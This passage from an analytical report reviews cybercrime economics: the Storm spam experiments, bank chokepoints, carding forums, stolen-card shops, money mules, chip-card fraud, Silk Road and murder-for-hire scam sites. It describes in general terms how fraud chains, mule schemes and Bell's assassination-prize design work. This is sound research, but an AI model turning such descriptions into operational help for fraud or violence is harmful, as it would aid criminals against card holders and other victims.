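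Sellers had a business reason to deliver the goods. A customer who received nothing could ask their bank to reverse the payment, and a seller with too many reversals could lose its account. Of the researchers' 56 test orders that went through, 49 arrived, and some of the other seven may have come after the researchers gave up their mailbox.

| Part of the chain | Supply and cost of replacement in 2010–11 |
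|---|---|
| Hijacked computers | Millions available, at 20 cents or less each |
| Web address | About 900 accredited registrars; under $1 each in bulk |
| Hosting | Thousands of providers; from about $30 a month |
| Goods | Many suppliers, mainly in India, China and the US |
| Account for card payments | Few willing banks; days or weeks to set up, with some revenue withheld |

### How many people bought anything

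Kanich and colleagues measured how often spam led to a sale by altering messages that a botnet called Storm was already sending. A few master servers issued Storm's instructions, "proxy" machines passed them on, and "worker" machines sent the email. Storm made an infected computer a proxy if other machines could reach it from the internet. The researchers infected eight computers, let Storm make them proxies, and changed the web links in the instructions that passed through.

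Recipients therefore got spam they would have received anyway, but its links led to harmless copies of Storm's websites. The copy of Storm's pharmacy site recorded what visitors put in their baskets and showed an error message when they tried to check out. Storm also sent fake electronic postcards to trick people into installing its malware. The researchers' version offered a harmless program that reported back if someone ran it.

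The experiment covered 469.9 million messages in March and April 2008. The table shows the pharmacy campaign and the larger of two postcard campaigns.

| Stage | Pharmacy | Postcard |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses targeted | 347,590,389 | 83,655,479 |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million |
| Visits to the website | 10,522 | 3,827 |
| Purchases attempted or programs run | 28 | 316 |

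The pharmacy made one sale for every 12.4 million messages. One person ran the program for every 265,000 postcard messages, a much higher rate that helps explain why botnet owners used spam to recruit new machines.

The 28 baskets were worth $2,731.88, or about $7.86 per million messages. If the affiliate programme kept half, the spammer earned about $3.93 per million. Renting a botnet to send a million messages cost a little under $80. In the profit model, the cost of an attempt (k) was about twenty times what it brought in, even though each message cost less than a hundredth of a cent.

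Storm kept advertising the pharmacy anyway. Kanich and colleagues suggest that Storm's owners were sending the advertisements themselves and so paid no rent. As evidence, they note that the pharmacy and postcard campaigns targeted almost the same mix of email providers, and that both used addresses harvested from infected computers. But Levchenko and colleagues describe renting as common by 2010, so other spammers presumably paid less or sold more per message.

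The researchers estimated that they had altered about 1.5% of Storm's activity. Scaling their results up to the whole network gives pharmacy sales of about $7,000 a day, and $3.5 million a year if the campaign never paused. A security expert at IBM had claimed that Storm's spam earned "millions and millions of dollars every day". The researchers' estimates are uncertain, because with only 28 sales, chance alone could shift them by a third or more, and the researchers could not confirm that the customers would have completed their payments. They also warned against applying their rates to other campaigns.

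### Finding the chokepoint

If sending spam was barely profitable, defenders might have been able to stop it by making one part of the chain more expensive. Levchenko and colleagues looked for the part that would be hardest to replace. From August to October 2010 they collected almost a billion web links from spam, visited the sites with automated browsers, and identified 45 affiliate programmes and shop brands selling medicines, replicas or software. They then attempted 120 purchases, each with a different card. Banks authorised 76 of them, enough to show where the money went.

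Three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods. The percentage is weighted by the amount of spam advertising each programme, so it does not measure sales. It also relies on the assumption that all the shops in a programme used the same bank, which was true of the test purchases with two exceptions.

Other parts of the chain were concentrated too; one Russian registrar, NauNet, supplied almost 40% of the web addresses. But a spammer who lost a web address could buy another within minutes, so NauNet was not a chokepoint. Replacing a bank took longer, because the seller had to find another that would accept risky customers and then wait days or weeks for an account. Follow-up purchases over the next four months showed that many programmes had changed banks, but only one new bank had appeared.

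Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American banks refuse certain card payments to the banks on such a list. They predicted that this would sharply reduce the money going into spam, because defenders could update the list faster than sellers could open accounts.

### What happened when brands complained

Card companies and brand owners soon tested a related approach, putting pressure on the sellers' banks. In June 2011 Visa classified online pharmacies as high-risk, raised its fines, and set stricter conditions for banks that took on such customers. Brand owners began making test purchases, identifying the seller's bank from the card records, and complaining to the card network. The network could then fine the bank or ultimately exclude it.

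In *Priceless* (2012), McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues tracked the results through 429 successful orders from 40 affiliate programmes over two years, and also obtained data on about 170 complaints. Nearly all accounts that drew a complaint disappeared within 30 days.

Sellers often found another bank. The researchers compared 48 accounts that had stopped working after a complaint with 185 that had stopped without one. The seller's next successful order went through a different bank in 69% of the cases with a complaint and about 45% of those without. Similar shares, 21% and 18%, had no further successful orders. Changing banks was still expensive, because banks commonly held back 10% of a risky seller's revenue for three to six months, and a seller that left in a hurry could forfeit more than $1 million.

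Sellers of pirated software suffered most. In November 2011 a large software company began complaining about every affiliate programme that sold pirated copies of its software, and it complained again whenever one of them found a new bank. Within weeks, programmes were telling their affiliates that they had closed. "The sun is setting on the OEM era," wrote one forum member, using the trade's name for pirated software. A Latvian bank that served several of these sellers collapsed at about the same time for unrelated reasons, so the complaints may not have caused all of the closures. But they can explain why the sellers had such trouble finding new banks.

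The pharmacy campaign was less thorough, and pharmacies had more ways to adapt. Some demanded photo identification to keep out investigators, which also drove away customers. One affiliate reported that only about 10% of orders were still going through. Others disguised what they sold. In 2010 nearly 90% of pharmacy payments carried the correct business code, but by the last two months of the study about 70% carried a false one, such as the code for cosmetics or groceries. Only a brand's owner could complain about sales of its products, so two programmes selling software kept their banks by dropping the complaining company's products.

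Some sellers tried other payment channels, including Bitcoin, but McCoy and colleagues report that among software sellers "by all accounts this has not been successful". Ransomware operators began accepting bitcoin a year later, and ransomware grew rapidly. Bitcoin was more useful for extortion than for selling software because a company that needs its files back has a strong reason to learn how to buy bitcoin, while a shopper who finds payment inconvenient can buy elsewhere or not at all.

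The results support the 2011 prediction that banking was the chokepoint, at least where defenders kept up their efforts. But McCoy and colleagues measured sellers' access to payments, so their study cannot show how much less spam people received.

### Forecasts from 2002 and 2004

Security researchers foresaw very large networks of hijacked computers before spammers relied on them. In *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) argued that a stealthy worm, a program that spreads between computers by itself, could take over more than ten million machines. They also studied how attackers could then control and update those machines, as Storm's owners later did every day.

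The paper's abstract warns that attackers could use hijacked computers to flood websites with traffic, steal or corrupt sensitive information, and disrupt the network. The forecast was right about the capability and about several kinds of misuse, but these were all attacks on computers or data, and the business that paid for many botnets was advertising. That business needed affiliate programmes, card payments and people willing to buy pills, none of which a study of worms would reveal. Unlike the worms, Storm spread by persuading people to install it.

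"Two years from now, spam will be solved," Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, told an audience at the World Economic Forum in January 2004, according to CBS News' report *Gates*. One proposed remedy was to give the sender a puzzle that only a person could solve. Another was to make the sender's computer solve a puzzle for each message, which would take little computation for a few messages but a great deal for millions. CRN's *Bill Gates' Spam Prediction Misses Target* adds that Gates relied on checking senders' identities and charging small fees for email.

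All these remedies dealt only with the sending of messages, and most assumed that spammers would use their own identities, money or computers. Botnets undermined that assumption. In late 2006, the blog post *What happened to the promised spam solution* complained that botnets had made address checks and identity verification "almost irrelevant". In 2009, Prince's *Bill Gates' Spam Solution Prediction Rings Hollow* described spam as still a nuisance to companies and consumers.

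In Datamation's *Gates Predicts Death of Spam*, a Microsoft spokesman gave a milder version of the forecast, saying spam would become "almost an afterthought". For users of large email services, this was closer to the truth by 2008. In Kanich and colleagues' tests, about one Storm pharmacy message in 15,000 reached a Gmail inbox, and none reached a Hotmail inbox. Providers did this by rejecting or filtering spam on arrival, without making senders pay.

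Laurie and Clayton's paper, written a few months after Gates's speech, is the clearest example of a forecast about a combination. They asked what would happen to puzzle-based postage if spammers could make other people's computers solve the puzzles. Their calculation goes as follows:

1. People send about 25 billion legitimate emails a day. To keep spam down to 1% of that number, spammers must send no more than 250 million.
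2. If spammers control a million hijacked machines, each machine must be limited to 250 messages a day.
3. A day has 86,400 seconds, so each puzzle must take about 346 seconds.
4. An average computer sends 75 legitimate emails a day, apart from mailing lists. It would need more than seven hours to solve the puzzles for them.

Many people send far more email than average, or turn on their computers only briefly. Using records from a large British internet provider, Laurie and Clayton estimated that puzzles this hard would obstruct 13% of customers during the hours when they sent email. If spammers had to buy their own computers, they estimated, puzzles of about 50 seconds might be enough, and these would obstruct about 1% of customers. Hijacking therefore made the required puzzle about seven times harder.

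Email services never adopted such puzzles universally, so nobody can check the conclusion directly. Later evidence supports the assumption about hijacked machines. In 2008, the blocklist that Kanich and colleagues monitored contained four to six million addresses at any one time, though one machine can appear under several addresses. In a September 2004 revision of their paper, Laurie and Clayton acknowledged that a more complex scheme might work if it excused legitimate senders from some of the puzzles.

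Laurie and Clayton had an advantage over the other forecasters because spammers were already hijacking computers at the time. Noticing that these computers would defeat a proposed defence was easier than predicting a new business.

### What AI-written text could change

Spammers automated their writing long before language models existed. Storm's master servers sent templates and lists of words to hijacked computers, which combined them into messages that varied enough to be harder to filter. Writing therefore cost almost nothing per message in 2008. To help spammers much, AI would have to get more messages past filters or persuade more readers to buy.

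The Storm figures suggest that a spammer renting a botnet at 2008 prices would have needed about twenty times as many sales per message to break even. Storm's owners, who apparently paid no rent, would have gained from any increase. Filters stopped so much of the pharmacy spam that, in principle, ten times as many messages could have got through and brought ten times the sales. But many filters also check the sender's address and the links in a message, which better wording doesn't change.

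Recent evidence on criminals' use of AI is only indirectly relevant to spam, and does not show whether AI has changed its volume or success. Hughes and colleagues found offenders using AI in automated, thin-margin schemes that resemble spam, but did not measure how much email spammers send or how many recipients buy. The phishing figures that Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite do not answer this question either, because they concern a different crime.

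A direct test would repeat the Storm experiment with some messages written by AI and others built from templates, and count the sales from each. Even if the AI messages sold more, the seller would still need a bank willing to take the customers' card payments.

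## Markets for stolen payment cards

After a hacker copies a million card numbers from a retailer's computers, someone has to turn them into goods or cash before the banks cancel the cards. This means visiting shops, using cash machines or receiving parcels, often in another country. A thief working alone could use only a tiny fraction of the numbers in time.

Peretti argues in *Data Breaches* that huge thefts of card data would be no more worrying than small ones if criminals could not distribute the data quickly and widely. Peretti, a US Justice Department lawyer, helped lead the prosecution of ShadowCrew, one of the online forums that made this distribution possible.

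### How forums connected the trades

Criminals call card fraud "carding". By the late 1990s, carders were trading card numbers online with the owners' names and addresses. Many met on Counterfeit Library, a discussion board for forged identity documents. CarderPlanet opened in May 2001 and had more than 7,000 members by August 2004, most of them in Russia and eastern Europe. ShadowCrew ran from 2002 until October 2004, when the US Secret Service shut it down. Forgers need data copied from a card's magnetic stripe to make a working counterfeit, and this data appeared on carding forums in 2002.

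The forums allowed people to specialise. Hackers could steal data without knowing how to use it, and forgers could make cards and documents without stealing anything. Others specialised in turning stolen data into cash. Kenneth Flurry, an American carder charged in the ShadowCrew case, received debit card numbers and PINs from people in Europe and Asia, withdrew cash from machines and sent them part of it.

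Fraudsters who don't know each other have good reason to distrust one another. A seller can take the money and send nothing, or sell the same card to ten people. The carding forum ShadowCrew appointed reviewers, who tested a product before its seller could advertise it. Carding forums also had areas for naming and banning members who stole from others. These measures gave sellers a reputation to protect, because cheating could lose them future customers. Reputation scores on lawful trading sites serve the same purpose. With *escrow*, a trusted third party holds the payment until the buyer has the goods. This reduces the risk further because neither side has to rely on the other's honesty.

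The forums and the magnetic-stripe data appeared in 2001 and 2002. By October 2004, ShadowCrew's members had traded at least 1.5 million card numbers, so trading reached this scale about two years after the forums and data appeared.

Closing the ShadowCrew forum did not end the trade in stolen cards, because carders could easily replace a forum. About a dozen similar organisations existed by 2006, and the two largest forums had nearly 20,000 member accounts between them in 2007. *All Your Cards Are Belong To Us* (2016) later found 25 carding forums.

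### How much money was in the markets

*An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Internet Miscreants* (Franklin, Paxson and colleagues, 2007) was an early attempt to measure the trade. The researchers recorded more than 13 million public messages from criminal chat channels over seven months in 2006. Participants often pasted card numbers into the channels, either as free samples or to have an automated service check them. After removing repeats and numbers that failed a standard test for typing errors, the researchers had 87,143 card numbers.

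They multiplied this by $427.50, the median loss in card fraud complaints to an American reporting centre, and got just over $37 million. Adding the bank balances that participants had pasted brought the total to more than $93 million.

The calculation assumes that every card still worked and that thieves could empty every account. Franklin and colleagues acknowledged that this probably overestimated the value of the posted data, but noted that sellers might have many more cards they had not posted. The bank total also includes $15.9 million in mortgage balances, which are normally debts rather than money anyone could steal. Schneier (2007), in *Understanding the Black Market in Internet Crime*, praised the study but called its data "extremely noisy".

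The security company Symantec instead counted the cards that sellers advertised. It put their total asking price at $163 million and their potential worth at $5.3 billion, assuming each card led to a typical fraud loss of $350.

In *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, Herley and Florêncio rejected both approaches. None of the studies had documented a completed sale, and the prices made little sense, because someone with a card that could yield hundreds or thousands of dollars would have little reason to sell it for 50 cents.

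Their answer uses the economist George Akerlof's theory of a "market for lemons", named after bad used cars. Suppose the quality of goods, q, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Sellers will accept any price above q, and buyers would pay up to 1.5q if they could see the quality. Every item could then change hands at a price that suited both sides. If only the seller can see the quality, trade breaks down:

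1. At a price p, only sellers with goods of quality p or below offer them.
2. The average quality on offer is therefore p/2.
3. Buyers will pay at most 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, which is less than the price.

This happens at every price, so nobody trades. Stolen card data fits the theory well because a buyer cannot tell whether a number works or how many other people have bought it. In the chat channels, even the service for checking cards appeared to be fake, perhaps so its operators could steal the numbers people entered.

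Herley and Florêncio suggest that the people who still traded in the channels were newcomers, people looking for long-term partners, people selling data they could not use, or cheats, known as "rippers". Established gangs could avoid the rippers by dealing repeatedly with trusted partners, so the most valuable business probably took place outside the channels.

They illustrate the cost of cheating with a card that sells for $3.50. If banks block 90% of fraud, a genuine card that could have yielded $350 yields $35 on average. A buyer who insists on doubling their money needs an average of $7 back per card, so only one card in five has to be genuine. The other four could come from rippers. This result depends heavily on the share of fraud that banks are assumed to block. If they blocked 98%, a genuine card would yield $7, and the same price would imply no cheating. Low prices show that buyers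 expected to make little from each card, but not whether they expected cheating or blocked fraud to reduce their returns.

Using similar reasoning, Herley and Florêncio reduced Symantec's figure of $5.3 billion to $82 million by assuming that a quarter of the advertised cards sold and that buyers doubled their money. They thought even that figure was high.

### What later records show

Court records from the ShadowCrew case support the sceptics. According to Peretti, the 1.5 million cards led to just over $4 million in actual losses, or less than $3 per card. Franklin and colleagues had assumed more than a hundred times as much. Police believed losses could have reached hundreds of millions of dollars if the forum had stayed open, so some of the cards may not have been used yet.

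Better evidence came from the leaked internal database of an online shop for stolen cards, which Aliapoulios, Ballard and colleagues analysed in *Swiped*. The database covered January 2015 to January 2019. Unlike the earlier researchers, they could see completed sales. They checked the data against test purchases made for banks, and found 96% of the database's Bitcoin addresses on the public ledger.

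The shop listed more than 19 million cards and sold about 7.8 million to nearly 68,000 accounts, for $103.9 million. It refunded $34.1 million of that, paid $46 million to the people who supplied the cards, and kept up to $23.8 million before running costs.

These records confirm that advertised goods are a poor measure of income. Multiplying the number of listings in the shop by Franklin and colleagues' loss per card would give more than $8 billion, but customers paid about $70 million after refunds. If customers doubled their money, as Herley and Florêncio assumed, they took in about $140 million, although the leak does not show their actual earnings.

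Claims Journal's *Cyber Thieves Make Millions Off High Profile Data Breaches* (2016), which reports research on criminal forums, estimates that a seller could earn between $250,000 and $1 million from a batch of 50 stolen cards, or at least $5,000 per card. The database also casts doubt on this estimate, because the median price of stripe data at the leaked shop was $13.91.

Yet $104 million is a lot for a market that the lemons theory suggests should barely function. The shop dealt with the problem by selling each card only once, letting buyers check many cards for 50 cents, and refunding those that failed. It paid suppliers commission only on sales it did not refund, so it acted much like an escrow service. Repeat customers accounted for 99% of spending on magnetic stripe data.

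Herley and Florêncio were therefore right about anonymous chat channels, but their argument does not apply to every open market in stolen data. Anyone could open an account at this shop, and it still did steady business for four years.

### Money mules and the limits of stealing more

Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, applied similar reasoning to stolen bank passwords. They limited their argument to American consumers. A rule called Regulation E protects these consumers against most losses from fraudulent electronic transfers, and many banks refund the full loss.

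Florêncio and Herley conclude that a bank transfer that needs only a password must be reversible, because banks refund customers who report a theft. If such transfers could not be traced or reversed, a dishonest customer could send money to their own hidden account, report it stolen and collect a refund, and banks could not afford to offer refunds.

A thief with a password can therefore move money but not keep it. Thieves get around this by using *money mules*, people who receive stolen money and pass it on, often after answering what looks like an advertisement for work at home. The bank can reverse the transfer into the mule's account, but not the mule's transfer to the thief. In the paper's example, a thief steals $9,000 and the mule keeps 10%.

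| | Before the bank discovers the fraud | After the bank reverses the first transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Account holder | −$9,000 | $0 |
| Mule | +$900 | −$8,100 |
| Thief | +$8,100 | +$8,100 |

The mule ends up losing exactly what the thief gains. If the mule cannot repay the money, a bank bears the loss.

Money mules seem to have been much scarcer than stolen passwords. One network of hijacked computers collected 8,310 bank passwords in ten days, a rate of about 303,000 a year. The journalist Brian Krebs interviewed more than 150 mules and found that most handled only one transfer, so using a year's worth of those passwords would have taken about 300,000 mules. Cisco said in a 2010 report that stolen credentials might outnumber available mules by as much as 10,000 to 1.

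A simplified calculation shows why stealing more passwords would add little. A gang with 300,000 passwords and one mule for every 10,000 has 30 mules. If each passes on $8,100, the gang collects $243,000. Doubling the number of passwords without recruiting more mules would leave that total unchanged, whereas ten more mules would add $81,000. In practice, extra passwords might help slightly by letting the gang choose accounts with more money in them.

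The Cisco ratio is only an upper estimate, and Florêncio and Herley say that banks' fraud detection could also be the bottleneck. They cite five thefts from organisations, reported by Krebs, in which the thieves took about $5 million in total and the banks blocked or recovered about $4 million. Either way, the difficulty lay in getting the money out. Asking prices are consistent with this, since sellers wanted at most about 5% of an account's balance for its password, leaving the rest for whoever could empty the account.

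According to *On Money Mules and Credential Theft* (jabenninghoff, 2012), Krebs objected that the main victims were small and medium-sized businesses, which have to bear such losses themselves. Florêncio and Herley had considered businesses only briefly, estimating that if thieves robbed 1% of America's 1.25 million smaller firms each year and took $10,000 from each, the total would be $125 million. But in the five thefts they cite, the organisations lost an average of about $206,000 even after the reversals. Reporters tend to cover large cases, so this average is probably not typical, but $10,000 may still be too low. Krebs's objection bears more on who suffers and how much they lose than on the bottleneck, since large thefts also need many mules.

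### Chip cards and the move online

A magnetic stripe holds the same data for every purchase, so anyone who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip contains secret data that a shop's terminal cannot read, which makes it much harder to copy. But online purchases use only the details that the customer types in, not the chip. Analysts therefore expected chip cards to push fraud out of shops and onto the internet. In this general form, the forecast gives no amount or date, so fraud figures can test only whether its direction was right.

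The prediction was right in Britain, which adopted chip cards from about 2004. Aliapoulios and colleagues cite research that found a strong shift from in-person fraud to remote fraud. By 2014, purchases made online, by phone or by post accounted for almost 70% of the £479 million in fraud losses on British cards.

The share has changed little since. FICO's *UK Demonstrates Resilience in the Face of Relentless Social Engineering Tactics* puts card fraud losses for 2025 at £594.9 million, of which £423.5 million (71%) came from remote purchases. The share in 2024 was just under 70%.

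Banks have since added protections for online purchases, including one-time passcodes sent to the customer. The consumer group Which? reports that these deterred fraudsters only briefly, and that cases of remote purchase fraud rose 13% in 2025 to a record 3.2 million. UK Finance (2026), the industry body that collects the figures, counts each defrauded card or account separately, so one victim can account for several cases. Fraudsters now trick customers into revealing the passcodes, then use them to make purchases or to add the cards to digital wallets on their own phones.

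The United States switched to chip cards later. From 1 October 2015, a shop that swiped a chip card's stripe became responsible for any loss from a counterfeit. According to a 2018 Federal Reserve study that Aliapoulios and colleagues cite, in-person fraud then fell by 20.9%, or $770 million, while remote fraud rose by 34.4%, or $1.2 billion. Fraud again shifted towards remote purchases, as expected, but total fraud rose by about $430 million. Online shopping was growing anyway, so the chip may not have caused all of the increase in remote fraud.

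The leaked shop's records show a much slower change.

| | Magnetic stripe data | Data for remote purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Cards listed, 2015–19 | 19 million | 448,000 |
| Share sold | 40% | 84% |
| Supplier's average commission | 55% | 81% |
| Median price in 2015 | $15.66 | $5.46 |
| Median price in 2018 | $12.75 | $14.55 |
| Share of revenue, 2015–19 | 95% | 5% |

The prices and commissions suggest that demand was moving towards remote fraud. But magnetic-stripe data still brought in 92% of the shop's revenue in 2018, three years after the rules changed, and the weekly supply of stolen cards had more than doubled since 2015.

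Counterfeiting survived because many American stores kept swiping cards. In 2018, 43% of in-person payments still used the magnetic stripe. Petrol pumps were exempt from the new rule. Some banks also kept issuing cards without chips, especially prepaid cards, perhaps because a chip card cost about $2.00 to make and a stripe card 8 cents. Of the prepaid cards that reached the stolen-card shop after October 2015, 77% had no chip. Buyers took 84% of the chipless American cards on offer, but only 35% of those with chips.

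Buyers could also avoid the chip by using foreign cards. These cards made up 7% of the shop's magnetic-stripe data but 14% of its stripe revenue, and messages to customers suggest that buyers used them in the United States. Fraud could therefore move to a country that still accepted the stripe, as well as to the internet.

For remote fraud, the bottleneck at this shop seems to have been the supply of stolen data. Almost all of it sold, and suppliers could demand a larger share of the price. More theft would probably have meant more sales, whereas Florêncio and Herley concluded the opposite about bank passwords. One shop may not represent the whole market, but its records suggest that the bottleneck can differ even between two kinds of data from the same cards.

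### Why the shift was easier to foresee than the markets

Someone forecasting the effect of chip cards in 2015 had several advantages. Thieves, buyers and shops for stolen card data already existed. The card companies had set a date for the change, and other major markets had already switched. The forecaster mainly had to ask which kinds of fraud chips would not prevent. Laurie and Clayton had a similar advantage in 2004, when they worked out how spammers would use computers that spammers were already hijacking.

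Predicting CarderPlanet in the late 1990s would have been much harder. Card numbers, forged documents and online discussion boards all existed, but so did many other things that criminals might have combined. Economic theory also gave a good reason to expect such a market to fail, since anonymous criminals would be selling goods that buyers could not inspect. Carders overcame this problem partly by reviewing sellers and banning cheats, which required organisation but no new technology.

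The forecast about chip cards was still incomplete because it covered where fraud would go but not how fast it would get there. Part of the American delay was predictable from the rules, which set a later date for petrol pumps than the October 2015 date for most shops. A forecaster could therefore have expected drivers to keep swiping cards at the pumps after October 2015.

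## Two forecasts about anonymous payment: drug markets and assassination markets

Ransomware, botnet spam and card forums are well documented because they all grew into large criminal businesses. Choosing only cases where the harm happened makes forecasting look easier than it was. A researcher who starts from such a case can usually find someone who described the harm early, but will not come across equally confident descriptions of harms that never happened.

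A fairer test is to follow several forecasts that similar people made about the same technologies at about the same time. Between 1988 and 1997, two American encryption enthusiasts, Timothy May and Jim Bell, predicted that anonymous networks and digital cash would create new illegal markets, including markets for murder. A large anonymous drug market opened in 2011 and grew quickly. Websites selling murder also appeared, but nobody has traced a killing to any of them.

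### May's anonymous markets

In *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto*, written in mid-1988, May forecast that two people would soon be able to talk, trade and agree contracts without learning each other's legal names. He expected networks to hide their identities by routing encrypted messages through many computers, and reputations to matter far more than credit ratings did at the time.

He thought these ideas would become affordable and "essentially unstoppable" within ten years, by about 1998. His list of helpful technologies includes satellites, smart cards and encryption chips, but no method of payment.

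May accepted that many official fears about drug dealers and tax evaders using the technology would prove valid. He also predicted a trade in national secrets and stolen material, and "abhorrent markets for assassinations and extortion". But he wrote most confidently about a market for anything that people could put into words and pictures, and he did not suggest that strangers would order drugs by post.

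In 1993 May tried out part of the idea with BlackNet, an anonymous invitation to sell secrets. A seller would encrypt an offer so that only BlackNet could read it, then post it to a public discussion group through remailers, servers that remove the sender's address. BlackNet would reply in the same way. Anyone could download the messages, so an observer could not tell who they were for.

A February 1994 copy of the BlackNet announcement asks for trade secrets and for product plans "from children's toys to cruise missiles". It offers to pay sellers by bank deposit, in cash posted at their own risk, or in credits that they can spend only on other BlackNet information.

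May soon admitted that he had written it. In *Untraceable Digital Cash, Information Markets, and BlackNet* (1997), he reported that nobody had used BlackNet for espionage, although he had received a few strange offers. He said the experiment had lacked only untraceable payment, which he expected to become well established within several years.

The 1997 paper also covers extortion and murder. May pictured an extortionist working from a home computer and a victim strongly motivated to obtain digital cash, which is close to how ransomware gangs later collected bitcoin. He thought that arranging a contract killing was usually the dangerous part, because people who ask around tend to attract the FBI's attention, and that anonymous contact and payment would remove most of this danger. In his scenario, an anonymous escrow service with a good reputation would hold the money until the victim was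 dead, but he did not discuss who would do the killing.

### Bell's prize for predicting a death

Bell began publishing his essay *Assassination Politics* in 1995. He proposed an organisation that would collect anonymous donations against the names of government officials and publish the total for each name. Anyone could submit a sealed prediction of the date of an official's death, and whoever got it right would collect the money anonymously. The killer would be best placed to predict the date, but the organisation would never know whether the winner had done more than guess.

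Bell added an entry fee to deter people from guessing at random. His example is a 50-year-old with about 10,000 days left to live. A random guess at the date of death has roughly one chance in 10,000 of being right, so a fee of one ten-thousandth of the prize would make guessing break even on average. Bell suggested charging up to one thousandth. At that maximum, a random guesser would lose about 90% of the fee on average, while a killer would pay $250 to win $250,000.

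According to Bell, the system had to keep donors and predictors anonymous, keep predictions sealed until they came true, and prove publicly that someone had made the prediction and that the organisation had paid. Encryption and digital cash would make all of this possible. In *Assassination Poltics 8* (1996), Bell reposted an article by a newspaper columnist who described the idea as depending on those two technologies alone. In a mailing-list message from January 1996, *re: Assassination Politics*, Bell called the developments all but technologically inevitable. He doubted that anyone above county commissioner would risk staying in office.

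Bell's reasoning depended on payment being the main obstacle. He thought it was comparatively easy to get away with murder but "a lot harder to reward the person who does it". Evidence from ordinary contract killings counts against this. *An Assessment of Hitmen and Contracted Violence Providers Operating Online* (Roddy and Holt, 2020) cites studies that put the average price at about $11,000 in Australia and $12,000 to $18,000 in Britain. Most of the Australian clients paid in full in advance. Clients usually found a killer through a friend or approached someone they already knew, and most killers in the studies were amateurs.

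People could therefore pay for a murder long before digital cash existed. Digital cash would let strangers pay each other, but they would also need a reason to trust each other.

### Silk Road

Silk Road, a website that opened in February 2011, combined four things that already existed. Tor hid the site and its visitors, buyers paid in Bitcoin, customer ratings showed which sellers delivered, and the drugs came by ordinary post. Bitcoin was the newest of the four. Tor's designers had described their system in 2004, and customer ratings and the post were older still.

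A buyer bought bitcoin at an exchange, placed an order and paid into escrow with Silk Road. The seller mailed the goods, and Silk Road then deleted the delivery address. When the parcel arrived, the buyer released the payment and rated the seller. Card forums had used reviews and escrow in much the same way.

In *Traveling the Silk Road*, Christin (2012) measured the trade by copying the site's public pages almost daily from February to July 2012. Buyers had to leave feedback, so he multiplied the number of feedback messages for each item by its average price. He estimated sales of about $1.22 million a month, of which Silk Road's operators kept about $92,000. The true figure was probably higher, because a buyer who ordered several units usually left one message, and some listings were hidden.

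The number of sellers rose from 220 in November 2011 to 564 the following July. About half left within 100 days of arriving, but 112 stayed throughout the study. Buyers gave four or five stars out of five in 97.8% of 184,804 ratings. Christin warns against reading too much into these ratings, because more than 99% of ratings in an earlier study of eBay were positive, and buyers who paid outside the escrow system could not leave a rating.

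Silk Road opened more than 22 years after May's manifesto and about 13 years after the date he had implied, but only two years after Bitcoin's launch. By the third year after that launch, the site's sales exceeded a million dollars a month. It grew even though the price of a bitcoin rose from about 30 cents in January 2011 to almost $32 in June, then fell to $2.50 in October.

May was right about the importance of reputation and about drug dealers, but wrong about what would sell best. On Silk Road, sixteen of the twenty largest categories were drugs, while books made up 3.9% of items on sale and digital goods 1.1%. May and Bell, like the cryptographers von Solms and Naccache, also overestimated how private the payment system needed to be, since Silk Road's customers were willing to use Bitcoin.

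### What became of assassination markets

In 2013 an anonymous developer opened a site called Assassination Market, which offered bitcoin prizes for predicting deaths, much as Bell had proposed. Its targets included Barack Obama, then the US president, and the economist Ben Bernanke. Both were still alive in November 2026. The site appeared defunct by 2015, and in 2018 somebody cashed out the donors' bitcoin.

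Most later sites offered a simpler service, in which a customer named a victim and paid a fee. Roddy and Holt examined 24 such sites in 2018 and 2019. Eighteen asked for payment up front, nine offered escrow, and five offered proof that the job was done. Roddy and Holt dispute that all the advertisements are known to be fake, because some sellers took trouble to appear genuine. But they studied only the sites' text and pictures, which a swindler could also produce, and they acknowledge that they could not check the sellers' claims.

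Stronger evidence comes from the sites themselves. Chris Monteiro, a systems administrator in London, broke into Besa Mafia and a few other sites and found records of 283 people who had paid. A New York Times investigation that the NZ Herald republished in 2020 quotes an email in which Besa Mafia's operator asked a contractor for fake videos: "I am not a murderer and I don't want anyone be murdered." According to the podcast Darknet Diaries, Monteiro first noticed the site after he wrote an online article calling all such services scams and someone in Romania edited it to make an exception for Besa Mafia. Vice's *The alleged scammers behind the most notorious murder for hire site* reports that Romanian authorities eventually arrested five men over the operation, which had received thousands of orders at $5,000 to $20,000 each.

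Bell was right that people would pay for murder online, but the sites that took their money were scams. The customers were often serious. A man in Minnesota paid Besa Mafia about $6,000 to have his wife killed, then killed her himself when nobody came. An American nurse received a 12-year prison sentence after sending $12,000 to another site.

Silk Road's rules banned the sale of assassinations. Its founder nevertheless tried to buy six, according to a US Justice Department statement quoted in Sophos' *Italian charged with hiring dark web hitman to murder his ex girlfriend*. The department had no evidence that anyone carried them out.

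One documented killing may be an exception. In October 2018 a gunman shot Yevgeniya Shishkina, a Russian police investigator, outside her home near Moscow. Police documents described in the BBC's *Russia police probe 'dark net' murder case* allege that the owner of a drug shop on Hydra, Russia's largest illegal drug platform, ordered the murder for a million roubles (about £12,000). A 17-year-old allegedly kept 400,000 roubles and passed the rest to a 19-year-old student, who did the shooting.

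Meduza's *I'm making this bitch's life hell* (2019), a summary of a longer BBC investigation, reports that the 17-year-old was already a coordinator for the shop, which had made more than 250,000 sales in under two years. The man accused of ordering the killing denied any part in it. If the allegations are true, the client did not need an assassination market because his drug business had already given him someone to ask and a reputation for paying. The gunman collected the weapon from a hiding place whose location he received online, as Hydra's customers often collect drugs. Police found him by searching records of taxi journeys, which anonymous payment did not hide.

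### Why drugs sold and murders did not

| Part | Drugs | Killings |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous contact | Tor | Tor |
| Payment between strangers | Bitcoin | Bitcoin |
| Cheap trial order | A few grams | None |
| Repeat custom | Common | Rare |
| Proof of delivery | The parcel arrives | A death, usually after the client has paid |
| Willing suppliers | 564 sellers by July 2012 | None confirmed on the dedicated sites |
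| Usual police response | Seizure of a parcel | A murder investigation |

Repeat custom gives drug sellers the same reason to be honest as sellers on the card forums. Cheating saves the seller s, the cost of filling the order. Honesty brings in n later orders, each with a profit of m. Honesty pays when

n × m > s

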